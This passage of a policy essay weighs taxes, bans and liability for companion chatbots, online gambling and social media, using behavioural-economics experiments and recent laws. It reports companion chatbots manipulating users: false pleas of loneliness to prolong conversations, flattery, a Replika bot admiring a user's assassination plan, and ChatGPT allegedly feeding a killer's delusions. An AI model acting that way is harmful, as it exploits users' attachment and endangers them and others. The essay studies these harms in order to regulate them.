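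### An experiment that could measure it

Economists developed a good design for this to study social media. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and recorded their screen time. They paid some users to cut down for about three weeks. They also gave some a tool for limiting their own future use, with no reward for using it. People who are happy with their habits have no reason to restrict themselves, so if use falls among those given the tool, they were probably using their phones more than they had wanted to in advance.

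People with the tool cut their use of social media and similar apps by a little over 20 minutes a day. The payments cut use by nearly an hour a day, and part of that reduction lasted after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Participants were also partly unaware of their self-control problems and gave too little thought to how habits form. Using a model that accounts for these findings, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), they urge policymakers to consider measures that help people follow their long-run preferences.

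The limits and the payments supply the two numbers needed to set an hourly tax. Suppose that people talk to a companion for an average of 60 minutes a day but would talk for only 48 if they could set a binding limit at lunchtime, and that each extra cent per hour on the price would cut their use by 2 minutes a day. Removing the bias would then cut use by 12 minutes a day, the same as raising the price by 6 cents an hour, so the internality is 6 cents an hour. The soda tax was calculated in the same way, by converting a gap in use into a sum of money.

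That figure depends on how attached users are. If each cent cuts their use by only half a minute, the same 12 minutes implies an internality of 24 cents an hour. Real figures could be higher still. In the social media experiment, paying people about $2.50 for each hour they gave up cut use by nearly an hour, while the limits cut it by a little over 20 minutes. This puts the overlooked harm at very roughly $1 an hour, before allowing for habits or for people who did not know they needed a limit.

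Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment for chatbots. Zhao and colleagues' trial comes closest, but they blocked AI for everyone in the two-week group, so participants never chose their own limits. A government also can't simply apply the 31 per cent figure to chatbots. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, calls social media and chatbots "vastly different" and objects to applying an "online addiction" narrative to both. The think tank is right on this point, because a person may scroll through videos without wanting to and still value every minute with a companion chatbot, or the reverse. An experiment on people who already use companion chatbots could test this, though it would need an exception for anyone who turned to the chatbot in a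 crisis after reaching the limit.

### When the next hour costs nothing

Even a well-measured tax rate would be difficult to charge, because most companion chatbot users either use a free service or pay a flat subscription. An extra hour costs them nothing, and a tax on the subscription would not change that.

Suppose an app charges $10 a month, which just covers its costs, and has two users who each overlook 6 cents of harm per hour. They average 50 hours a month, so the government adds a $3 tax to each subscription.

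| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of conversation a month | 5 | 95 |
| Overlooked harm a month | $0.30 | $5.70 |
| The most this user would pay a month | $11 | $60 |
| Response to the $3 tax | Cancels | Still talks for 95 hours |
| Response to a tax of 6 cents an hour | Keeps the app | Keeps the app but talks less |

The flat tax takes $1 of enjoyment from the light user to prevent 30 cents of harm, and it does not reduce the heavy user's $5.70 of harm. A tax per user has the same weakness.

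The government could charge the provider for each hour of use instead. Users might still see no price, but the provider would have a new reason to limit their hours. Suppose a free app earns 5 cents an hour from advertising. It gains by sending a user a message at midnight that starts another hour of conversation. With a charge of 6 cents an hour, it would lose a cent on that hour, so it might drop the message or have the chatbot suggest going to bed. The charge is less needed for a subscription app, where extra hours add computing costs without raising the fee. But the company may still profit from long conversations if attached users are more likely to renew.

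But hours are a crude measure of the harm. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people given the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people given text. After allowing for time spent, the voice group was less emotionally dependent and slightly less lonely than the text group. An hourly charge would push companies towards text. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more in people who had used ChatGPT for longer overall, but daily minutes of use made no difference.

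A regulator could instead base the charge on a chatbot's design. Kirk and colleagues had an AI system score 100 models from 1 to 10 on how much they tried to form a relationship with the user, and the scores rose by nearly a point a year between 2023 and 2025. A regulator could run a similar test and charge more for higher scores. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, and people found the warmest version off-putting. A charge that rose steadily with warmth might lead the maker of an overbearing chatbot to reduce its warmth to the level that creates the most attachment. Companies could also train their models to behave coolly during the test. Charging for attachment itself would avoid both problems, but the regulator would have to survey users.

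### Who is responsible for the attachment

Unlike a bag of potato chips, a companion chatbot adapts to the person using it, and its maker can keep adjusting it. Suppose a company tests two replies to a user who says goodnight, one that says goodnight back and one that pleads that the chatbot will be lonely. If the company keeps the second because people stay ten minutes longer, it has helped cause the mistake that a sin tax would correct.

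The objection from paternalism is weaker when a company has manipulated the user, because the user then has a complaint against the company. Charging the company also respects the user's judgement more than charging the user would. This still isn't a standard Pigouvian charge, since the user is the company's customer and not a bystander, and the case is closer to one of misleading advertising.

Companies may also create attachment without planning to. Kirk and colleagues explain that developers usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when a warm manner is most appealing. Flattery may raise a similar problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that these effects emerge over time. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model of AI regulation, a developer gains nothing from removing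 a harm that its customers do not notice.

Cooter's distinction between prices and sanctions helps to decide how to treat a chatbot's warmth and its false pleas of loneliness. No amount of false pleading is useful, so a law might as well forbid it. But some people enjoy warmth or find it comforting, and officials do not know how much is best. If a charge has a place here, it is for features like warmth.

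### Lawmakers have mostly chosen bans

New York has the strictest law so far. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S 9051, on 28 October 2026 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer "unsafe" companion features to anyone under 18. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve such features, including claims to be human or to have feelings, flattery, emotional appeals and encouragement to keep conversations secret. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and can ask a court to make a company hand over its profits or destroy an algorithm. The public will be able to file complaints on a state website (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026).

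These penalties are sanctions rather than taxes, since paying $25,000 does not give a company the right to keep flattering a child. The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for customer service and some work tools. This breadth makes sense given how many people use general assistants for companionship.

The evidence supports some of the twelve items better than others. Kirk and colleagues found that warm, humanlike behaviour increased attachment, so the ban on simulated emotion has a reasonable basis, at least if children respond as adults do. New York also stops a chatbot from using personal information that a child gave it in an earlier session, but in the trial, giving the model a memory of past conversations had little effect on most outcomes. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who doubts that anyone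 can say where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

California began with lighter rules. SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. In September 2026, Newsom signed another law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. The following month, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. In August 2026, ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and several in Congress.

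Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that people resist such laws partly because they see the laws as bans. It suggests treating an unsafe companion chatbot like a faulty car, which the maker must recall and fix. A recall would suit a chatbot better than a cigarette, because the company can remove the addictive feature and keep the rest of the product.

Taxes have had less attention. In April 2026 a commentary in Fortune (2026) proposed a "digital harm tax" on technology companies to protect children, modeled on green taxes on pollution. It quotes Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing social media companies, who says the companies will keep addicting children until doing so is "less profitable than safety by design". Her point about incentives is sound, but it supports a large fine just as well as a tax. The comparison with pollution is weaker, because the harmed child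 is the company's own user, not a third party. A green tax is also charged per unit, such as a ton of carbon, and there is no agreed unit of digital harm.

ITIF would prefer a system for flagging child users, better parental controls and lessons in digital literacy, and it calls the stricter approaches overly restrictive. A tax is less open to that complaint than a ban because it leaves the product on sale. But the think tank's doubts about addiction are a bigger problem for a tax than for a ban. Legislators can ban chatbots from encouraging secrecy because they think it is wrong, without knowing how much harm it does, but to set a sin tax they would have to know how much of the harm users overlook.

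### Children

Mill limited his principle to adults, and few people object to protecting a ten-year-old from a product the child has freely chosen. A child's use could also justify a higher tax. In the chatbot example at the start, the damage was 90 cents, but the tax was only 40 cents because the user had allowed for the other 50. We can't assume that a young child has allowed for any of the damage, so the internality could be close to the full 90 cents.

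That is a reason to do more to protect children, but it does not make a tax the right way to do it. Children seldom pay for these services, so a higher price would affect them only if a parent noticed it or the company redesigned the service. A tax would also let a company keep offering children a manipulative companion as long as it earned enough to pay the tax. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) favors treating companions like medical products, which regulators can keep away from children altogether.

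The evidence about minors is weak because the main trials studied adults. The youngest large group was the first-year university students, and UBC's researchers caution that their study does not show chatbots to be harmful. Lawmakers are therefore acting on behalf of the group with the strongest moral claim to protection, but with the least evidence. That is defensible when the rule takes little away from them. A child who can still get help with homework loses little if the chatbot is barred from claiming to love them, but an isolated teenager who loses all access to a chatbot could lose something valuable.

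New York's rule will also burden adults. A company may accept a user's word that they are under 18 but not that they are an adult, so adults who want a warm companion will have to show their age some other way. The law requires companies to offer more than one method, including one that either does not depend on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Some adults will still object to having to show their age for a private conversation.

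### When attachment hurts someone else

Occasionally the harm extends beyond the user. Browning (2026), a retired judge, describes a growing number of incidents in which companions have instigated violence and self-harm among vulnerable adults. In 2021 a 19-year-old man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied admiringly. Nobody was hurt, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. A lawsuit filed in 2025 alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. It is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed in such cases, because the user may already have been seriously ill.

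A more ordinary harm to others could be much more common. If people ask ChatGPT questions they would once have asked a friend, the friend loses some company too. Zhao and colleagues measured only the effect on users. If the friends' loss were substantial, it would give a Pigouvian reason to charge even users who know exactly what they are giving up, though the charge would have to cover general assistants as well as companions.

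For violence, liability makes more sense than a tax on use. Suppose one user in ten million commits an attack because of a companion chatbot, and each attack does $10 million of harm. The average harm is $1 per user, and a tax of that amount would be easy to collect. But a company that had trained its chatbot to discourage talk of killing would pay as much per user as one that had not. If victims could sue when a chatbot had encouraged an attack, the careful company would expect to pay less.

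## Online gambling and gambling-style AI features

Lawmakers have mostly tried to ban manipulative features in companion chatbots, so governments have little experience taxing them. Governments have taxed online gambling for years, and it resembles companion chatbots in some ways. Adults choose it freely, some come to regret it, and the company can adjust the product to keep them playing.

### Britain raised its tax and India banned the games

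Britain's remote gaming duty applies to online casino games and slots. It taxes the operator's winnings, which are the stakes it takes minus the prizes it pays out. On 1 April 2026 the rate rose from 21 to 40 per cent, so a site that takes £100 in stakes and pays out £94 now owes £2.40 instead of £1.26.

The government's two stated aims were to raise revenue and to discourage companies from pushing customers towards online casino games, which its policy paper, *Gambling duty changes* (2025), describes as generally considered more harmful than other gambling. The paper estimated that the full package of changes would raise £810 million in the first year and £1.155 billion by 2030–31. The package also abolished bingo duty and will raise the tax on most online betting from 15 to 25 per cent in April 2027. HM Treasury's *The Tax Treatment of Remote Gambling* also begins with the public finances.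 Mill's exception for taxes that raise needed money would cover the revenue aim.

The second reason concerns companies' behaviour more than players' choices. Under the new rate, an operator keeps 60p of every pound a customer loses on slots, but 85p of every pound lost on most football bets (75p from April 2027). It therefore gains less than before by steering football fans towards slots.

So far the duty has raised a lot of money. Tupikova (2026), in *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July*, reports that receipts in the first month to reflect the new rate were 108 per cent higher than a year earlier. The rate rise alone would have increased receipts by about 90 per cent, so operators' taxable winnings probably grew by about 9 per cent. The duty made up 35 per cent of all gambling tax receipts between April and July 2025 (*UK Betting and Gaming Statistics commentary (April 2025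 to July 2025)*, 2025) and half between April and July 2026 (*UK Remote Gaming Duty Now Half Of All Gambling Tax Receipts*, 2026).

There is no sign yet that players are losing less. Online casinos won £1.6 billion from them between April and June 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission*). That is about 12 per cent above the quarterly average for the previous year, when casinos' winnings grew by 14.8 per cent (annual figures from Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). Players may still have staked less than they otherwise would have, because casinos also win more when they pay out a smaller share of stakes.

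India also began with a heavy tax. From October 2023 it charged 28 per cent on the full amount that players deposited for online money games, whereas many companies had been paying 18 per cent on their commission alone. If a company kept 10 rupees of a 100-rupee deposit, its tax rose from 1.80 rupees to 28, nearly three times what it earned. In August 2025 Parliament banned all online money games, including games of skill such as fantasy cricket. The ban gave up the tax revenue and, in Cooter's terms, replaced a price with a sanction. People who offer the games face up to three years in prison, but the law does not punish players.

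### What sports bettors overlook

The British government did not publish an estimate of the harm that players overlook, but *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) gives one for American sports betting. The researchers used social media advertisements to recruit people who bet at least once a week and had wagered at least $100 in the past month. The final sample of 444 people answered three surveys over two months in 2024 and linked their betting accounts so the researchers could see their actual bets.

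To measure over-optimism, the researchers asked people how much they expected to win or lose per $100 wagered over the next 30 days. The average participant expected to break even but lost $7.50 per $100. Offering money for accurate predictions did not change the answers, so people were probably not just boasting.

To measure self-control, the researchers offered a "Bet Less Bonus" of $6 for every $10 that a person cut from average daily betting. Cutting $10 a day for 30 days means betting $300 less, so the bonus worked like a 2-cent rise in the price of wagering a dollar. Participants' choices between the bonus and various fixed payments showed how much they valued it. The researchers calculated that people who trusted themselves to bet sensibly would have valued it at $15.72 on average, but participants valued it at $17.58. They were in effect willing to pay the $1.86 difference to prevent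 $274 of their own future betting, or 0.7 cents per dollar. They also predicted fairly well how much they would bet, so they did not seem to underestimate their self-control problems.

The two biases together average about 8.5 cents per dollar after adjustments. The best tax is lower, at 4.97 cents, because the heaviest bettors are less over-optimistic and get more weight in the joint formula. American taxes averaged about 2 cents per dollar wagered in 2023, and Brown and colleagues estimate that raising them to 4.97 cents would cut betting by about 30 per cent. The sample was better educated than weekly bettors overall and seemed less biased, so the right rate for everyone could be higher.

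Most of the internality here comes from a mistaken belief, but information may not be an adequate substitute for a tax. When the researchers showed participants their past results, their predictions did not become more realistic. Participants on average already had a fair idea of how much they had lost, but they expected to do better next time. Voluntary betting limits helped a little, but many people who recognised a self-control problem chose not to set one, perhaps because they wanted to keep their options open. These findings are discouraging for proposals to solve overuse of chatbots with disclosures or optional limits.

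### One rate for very different gamblers

Most of the gambling industry's income comes from a small minority of gamblers. Brown and colleagues cite data from British operators in which the top 5 per cent of bettors accounted for 64 per cent of sportsbook revenue in 2023. *Sensible sports betting* (2026), from the American Institute for Boys and Men, also attributes most of the industry's profits to a small share of bettors and proposes reforms to prevent their catastrophic losses without banning betting.

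Bettors also differ in how badly they misjudge their returns. In the experiment, 9 per cent were too pessimistic, while 10 per cent were too optimistic by more than 20 cents per dollar. If the government could set the right rate for each person, the gain would be $11.50 per bettor per week, compared with $5.70 under the best single rate.

A tax's effect on a heavy gambler depends largely on how strongly he responds to it. Suppose he wagers $5,000 a month and loses 9.5 cents per dollar, and the tax adds 3 cents to that loss.

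| Response to the tax | Wagered per month | Lost per month, including the tax |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $5,000 | $475 |
| Bets 30 per cent less | $3,500 | $438 |
| Bets 15 per cent less | $4,250 | $531 |
| Does not cut back | $5,000 | $625 |

Unless the gambler cuts his betting by at least 24 per cent, he loses more money than before. The experiment is somewhat reassuring, because heavy bettors and over-optimistic bettors expected to cut back proportionally more than others if the price rose. But they were answering a hypothetical question, and people who volunteer their betting records to researchers may have more self-control than the gamblers who most need help.

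It may be better to tax different kinds of bet at different rates. A parlay pays out only if the bettor correctly predicts several results, and sportsbooks reportedly keep 20 to 30 per cent of the money wagered on them. People who bet on parlays were much more over-optimistic than others. If parlays themselves cause this over-optimism, Brown and colleagues calculate that the best tax rate on them is more than three times the rate for other bets. Separate rates would then recover about half of the benefit that a single rate misses. Britain similarly taxes casino games at a higher rate, though its categories are much broader.

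### Who bears a tax on operators' winnings

The 4.97-cent tax would apply to every dollar wagered. Britain and nearly all the American states with legal betting tax operators' winnings instead, and players may never notice such a tax. Brown and Ohl (2026), in *Tax Design and Incidence in Sports Betting*, explain that taking one more online bet costs a sportsbook almost nothing, so the odds that earn it the most before tax also do so after tax. Suppose a sportsbook can keep 9 cents per dollar on $100 million of bets, or 11 cents per dollar on $78 million. The first choice brings in $9 million and the second $8.58 million. A 50 per cent tax halves both figures, so the sportsbook still earns more from the first.

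American evidence fits this reasoning. Tax rates on sportsbook revenue range from 6.75 per cent in Iowa to 51 per cent in New York, yet the big companies offer the same odds in every state. When New York legalised online betting in 2022, the average tax rate that DraftKings and FanDuel faced nationally rose by 8.6 percentage points, but neither company raised its prices enough to preserve its margin. Companies seem to cut marketing instead. Where the tax rate is 10 percentage points higher, they spend 19 per cent less on local television advertisements and their sign-up offers are worth 13 per cent less, though other differences between states could explain part of this.

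In July 2025 Illinois began taxing operators 25 cents per online bet, rising to 50 cents after an operator's first 20 million bets in a fiscal year. FanDuel and some others added a fee to every bet, while DraftKings charged one only on small bets and a few companies raised their minimum stakes. Players therefore faced higher prices. But 50 cents is a tenth of a $5 bet and a thousandth of a $500 one, so a tax per bet puts the most pressure on people who bet small sums for fun.

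A tax on dollars wagered would avoid that problem and, per dollar raised, reduce betting about eight times as much as a tax on winnings. Yet Brown and Ohl conclude that it would do more harm overall. In their main calculation, society loses $1.65 for each extra dollar raised by a tax on wagers, even after counting the mistakes it prevents, compared with 17 cents for a tax on winnings.

This seems to contradict the experiment, which Brown also worked on, but the experiment's tax calculation left out the sportsbooks' profits. The joint formula also assumed that the price just covers the cost of the product, whereas bettors lose about 9.5 cents on every dollar to a company whose cost of taking another bet is close to zero. That margin already discourages more betting than a 5-cent tax on a product sold at cost would. The result depends on those low costs. If costs made up 62 per cent of the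 price, the tax on dollars wagered would bring a small net benefit. The result also depends on treating a dollar of sportsbook profit as equal to a dollar kept by a bettor, which a government worried about problem gambling might reject.

Britain's operators may not behave exactly like the American ones. *Gambling duty changes* says they might offer worse odds or smaller payouts, and they can also share the tax burden in other ways. iGB's *How the UK's gambling tax hike is hurting B2B suppliers* (2026) reports that operators are rethinking their deals with the firms that supply their games. Goldsmith's *How has the UK operator landscape changed since the RGD hike* (2026) describes job cuts and betting-shop closures, and says the biggest companies are likely to gain customers from smaller ones.

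### Sites that pay no tax

Higher taxes make it easier for illegal sites to compete. The licensed casino that pays back £94 of every £100 staked used to keep £4.74 after duty and now keeps £3.60. An unlicensed site that pays no duty could pay back £96 and keep £4, earning more than the licensed casino while offering players a better deal. Players who switch avoid the tax, as people do when they buy soda outside a city that taxes it, and may also lose protections that licensed sites must provide.

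Most of the British warnings about this come from the gambling industry or from projections. Evans (2026), in *H2 report finds offshore online market growth linked to tax hike*, describes a forecast that offshore gambling will grow. The industry's lobby group, the Betting and Gaming Council, warned that unlicensed bookmakers could take £1 billion in Premier League bets a season, a figure that Tupikova (2026), in *The BGC Puts £1bn on the Black Market*, calls arguable. Football bets are a poor test of the 40 per cent duty because they fall under betting duty, which has not gone up yet. The industry repeated its warning in October 2026, when the Budget raised the duty on gaming machines to 25 per cent (Goldsmith, 2026, *UK industry warns of illegal market surge following 5% rise in MGD*).

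In the American experiment, only about 4 per cent of the betting that people gave up for the bonus moved to illegal sites. This is the best direct evidence available, but it covers a short period and relies on people admitting to illegal bets. A long-lasting tax gives players more time to find alternatives. The shift to illegal sites could be larger under a ban like India's, which leaves no legal site for playing for money. India tries to limit this shift by forbidding banks to process payments for the games.

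### Losses that families and lenders share

When a gambler loses the rent money, the rest of the family suffers too. *Gambling Away Stability* examined this using records of Americans' purchases, investments and transfers to betting sites, and the fact that states legalised online betting at different times. STPP (2026), a policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports an estimate that each extra dollar of online sports betting reduces a household's net savings by 99 cents. People seem to pay for betting mostly out of savings, without cutting back much on other entertainment. STPP also reports that internet searches for help with gambling addiction rose 23 per cent above their expected level after legalisation.

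A gambler's spouse and children neither use nor provide the product, so they count as bystanders. Brown and Ohl also give harm to household members who do not bet as an example of an externality. But a couple who share their money may have agreed on a gambling budget, in which case the gambler has already taken the spouse's loss into account. That is plausible for £10 a week on the football but not for a secret account, and children have not agreed to either. Some of the harm is not financial. Brown and Ohl cite a study in which Matsuzawa and Arnesen argue that legalisation led to more violence between partners.

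Whether a loss is classified as harm to the gambler or to others affects the reason for a tax more than the rate. Suppose a man overlooks 8 cents of loss per dollar he bets, and half of every loss comes out of his wife's spending. The overlooked harm is 4 cents to him and 4 to her, so adding her 4 cents to the 8 would count them twice. If another man knows exactly what he will lose but does not care about his wife's half, only a Pigouvian charge of 4 cents applies to him.

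If a gambler and his wife share a bank account, she pays part of such a charge, whereas a factory's neighbours do not pay its pollution tax. The family in the table is $56 a month poorer if the man responds by betting only 15 per cent less. So although harm inside the household is a good reason to act, a tax may be a poor way to do it. Letting a family member ask for a limit on the gambler's account would protect the money more directly, though it would raise problems of privacy and control.

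Lenders are a different case because they agreed to take a risk and charge interest for it. Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio found, in the credit records of about 7 million Americans, that people were about 10 per cent more likely to go bankrupt where online betting was legal. If lenders respond by raising interest rates for everyone, careful borrowers pay for other people's gambling. Like the shared insurance costs of soda drinkers, this burden depends on the rules of the market. Britain addressed part of the problem in 2020 by banning gambling with credit cards.

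### Predicted losses and random rewards

AI can personalise gambling by predicting which customers are worth a bonus. Brown and Ohl quote DraftKings telling investors in 2024 that it had made significant progress in identifying customers with lower lifetime values, especially in high-tax states. A tax on sportsbooks' winnings could make this kind of targeting worse. A $200 bonus is worth offering only if the sportsbook expects the customer to lose more than $250 under a 20 per cent tax, or more than $400 under a 50 per cent tax. A higher tax therefore gives the company reason to stop offering bonuses to casual players and save them for the people likely to lose the most. Better predictions let it do this more precisely. Banning bonuses for customers who show signs of a gambling problem would address this targeting more directly.

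Companion apps can also borrow from gambling. ITIF lists features that keep young people engaged online, including random tokens, daily log-in rewards and loot boxes, which are packages of virtual items that buyers cannot see in advance. It worries that a chatbot could lead a child to give up sleep by unlocking rewards after a certain amount of conversation, and that a companion might act sad or distant when a user misses a day.

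Few of these features fit the usual legal idea of gambling, in which someone pays for a chance to win something of value.

| Feature | User pays | Result depends on chance | Prize can be turned into money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online slot machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid draw for a companion's new outfit or voice | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Surprise reward for continuing to chat | No | Yes | Usually not |
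| Fixed bonus for logging in every day | No | No | Usually not |

Under British law, a game of chance counts as gambling only if the prize is money or something worth money, and in 2022 the government decided not to extend the law to loot boxes. A paid draw in a companion app would therefore probably escape the 40 per cent duty unless users could sell what they won. Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal in 2018, so the same draw could well be unlawful there. Neither approach covers free rewards, but Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits giving points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement, whether or not the user pays. A fixed daily bonus seems to remain legal under that wording.

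### Taxing the draw or removing it

A general tax on an app's revenue would not discourage random draws. Suppose a companion app can earn $10 per user by selling outfits at listed prices, or $12 by selling chances to win them. A 40 per cent tax on all revenue leaves the company $6 from listed prices or $7.20 from draws, so it still prefers draws. If the tax applies only to draws, the company keeps $10 from listed prices or $7.20 from draws, so it switches to listed prices. Any tax on draws above about 17 per cent would be enough to make it switch.

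This may be a weaker argument for a special tax than it looks, because the tax would not stop an app that earns $20 per user from its draws. After the 40 per cent tax, the app would keep $12, which is still more than $10. Some of that extra money may come from users who enjoy the surprise. But the draws that earn the most could also be the ones whose buyers are most mistaken about their chances or least able to stop. In that case, the tax would remove the milder draws and leave the worst ones.

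A ban would remove both, and users would lose fairly little if they could still buy the same outfit at a listed price. Losing only the random element of a purchase is a much smaller loss than losing a whole activity such as betting. Brown and colleagues asked participants how much they would need to be paid to give up betting for 30 days, and the answers suggested that the average person valued betting more than the loss they overlooked, so a complete ban on betting would have left participants worse off on average.

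Bans need enforcement too. The researcher Leon Xiao found in 2022 that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes, four years after the regulator declared them illegal.

*Taxing and Regulating Vices* (Immordino, Menichini and Romano, 2016) models a government that can tax a harmful product, restrict it, or do both. In the model, taxes waste some money in collection, and restrictions reduce people's enjoyment. If both drawbacks are moderate, the best policy combines a tax with restrictions. However, the model assumes that all consumers are alike, so it offers little guidance on products where a small group suffers most of the harm.

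A tax on revenue would collect nothing directly from free rewards, but the company still benefits when users stay longer, so a rule about the design is more practical. ITIF prefers parental controls here too, such as the federal CHATBOT Act's option to switch off rewards (the Act was introduced in April 2026). That option would help children whose parents use it, but not other children or adults.

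If a government wanted to tax paid draws sold to adults, it could not use the 4.97-cent figure from sports betting. Sports bettors overrate their skill at picking winners, but Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which lottery players, who have no skill to overrate, did not overestimate their returns on average. People who buy a draw in a companion app might resemble either group. Researchers could find out by asking them what they expect to win and comparing the answers with what they get.

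## Per-user taxes on social media in Chicago and Illinois

In January 2026 Chicago began taxing social media companies according to how many users they have, and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The number of users has much less to do with harm than the money players lose, which is what makes a gambling tax rise. The social media taxes are probably the closest existing taxes to a levy on companion chatbots, because they fall on companies that profit from holding people's attention and politicians defend them partly as a response to concerns about users' mental health.

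### What the two governments charge

Chicago charges a social media company 50 cents a month for every user in the city above the first 100,000. The city council passed the tax in December 2025 by 30 votes to 18. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, is suing the city, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the ordinance at length. The tax's stated purpose is "revenue generation for the City of Chicago", and the money goes into a fund for mental and behavioural health services.

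Mayor Brandon Johnson's spending plan also gave a reason based on harm. According to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026), the plan cited research finding that social media damages mental health, particularly among young people, and concluded that social media companies should pay their fair share of the cost of treatment.

The city first expected to collect $31 million in 2026. In June it raised the forecast to $49.2 million (Reed, 2026, *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan*). At $6 per user per year, that implies about 8 million taxable users. Chicago has only 2.7 million people, but someone with accounts on three large platforms counts as three users.

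Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois version on 16 June 2026 as part of the state budget. The law calls the charge a fee. EisnerAmper's *Illinois Enacts Statewide Social Media Platform Fee* (2026) gives the monthly rates: 10 cents for each user between 100,000 and 500,000, 25 cents for each user between 500,000 and 1 million, and 50 cents for each user above 1 million.

| Users in Illinois | Monthly fee | Average per user |
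|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 500,000 | $40,000 | 8 cents |
| 1 million | $165,000 | 16.5 cents |
| 5 million | $2,165,000 | 43 cents |

The state expects the fee to raise about $200 million a year. Pritzker and other supporters say it will make companies pay for the damage their platforms do to society. Bilyk (2026), in *Illinois ‘social media tax’ unconstitutional, illegal, lawsuit says*, doubts that the platforms do any. Chicago's tax will apparently continue alongside the state fee, so each additional Chicago user could cost a very large platform $1 a month.

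### Whether a chatbot would count as social media

Chicago's definition of social media covers websites and apps that let people "view, share, and otherwise engage with images, videos, and audio" in formats that include memes, live streams and "artificial intelligence". This most naturally means that a video made with AI counts like any other video. But a companion app that sends pictures of its character and talks aloud also gives people images and audio to engage with, unlike a chatbot that only exchanges text.

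The exclusions leave it unclear whether the tax covers AI assistants and companion apps. BDO's *Chicago Introduces Social Media Tax, Increases Personal Property Lease Transaction Rate* lists news organisations, search engines, email and online video games among the exclusions, and Moss Adams (2026) adds cloud computing. BDO describes the taxed activity as engaging with media content substantially for entertainment and enjoyment. The maker of a general assistant could argue that most of its users want help with work, but a companion company could hardly argue that. In February 2026, when the city was still writing its guidance, EY (2026) advised companies that are not mainly social media businesses to check whether their social features were significant. A companion app with pictures, voices and a feed where users post might therefore owe the tax.

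Illinois's definition is less likely to cover a chatbot. KPMG (2026) lists three conditions: people can open an account, they can make content that other users see, and the service is primarily a medium for interacting with other users' content. A private conversation with ChatGPT fails the last condition, because the model writes the replies and no other user reads them. Character.AI is a harder case because its users design characters that strangers then talk to. Those strangers are interacting with something another user made, even though the company's model writes the replies.

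The same definition may cover services that few people worry about. Techdirt's *Illinois’ Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (2026) quotes a Washington Post editorial warning that the definition might include a hiking app or a dating service. Illinois could therefore tax an app where people review walking trails but not a chatbot that a teenager talks to every night as a simulated boyfriend.

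### The same charge for light and heavy users

NetChoice complains that Chicago's tax is the same whether a person uses a site for five minutes a month or five times a week. The group uses this to argue that the city is not really taxing amusement, but it is also the main economic objection to the tax, because most of what could change the harm has no effect on what the company owes.

| Change | Likely effect on harm | Effect on Chicago's tax |
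|---|---|---|
| A user doubles the time spent on the platform | More harm | None |
| A 14-year-old joins in place of an adult who leaves | Probably more harm | None |
| The company turns off autoplay and midnight alerts | Less harm | None |
| A user who visits once a month closes the account | Hardly any | 50 cents a month less |

A company can lower its tax bill only by having fewer users, and it has the most reason to drop the people who use it least. Suppose a platform earns 30 cents a month from someone who visits once a week and $10 from someone who scrolls for three hours a day. After a monthly tax of 50 cents per user, it loses 20 cents a month on the first person and still makes $9.50 on the second. If it reacts at all, it will close the occasional user's account. A flat tax on chatbot subscriptions had the same flaw.

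A well-designed tax could correct for the harm that users overlook, but that harm grows with the hours they spend on a platform. For someone who spends an hour a day, a tax of 50 cents a month comes to less than 2 cents an hour, far below the very rough $1 an hour implied by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment.

Illinois has also prevented the fee from working as a sin tax usually does, by raising the price to users. The law forbids platforms from trying to recover the fee by charging people more or offering them fewer features based on their location, and it lets individuals sue over violations. That protection is reasonable if the company is at fault, but it means the fee gives users no reason to spend less time online. The fee would have to give the company a reason to change its product instead, and a charge based on the number of users doesn't do that.

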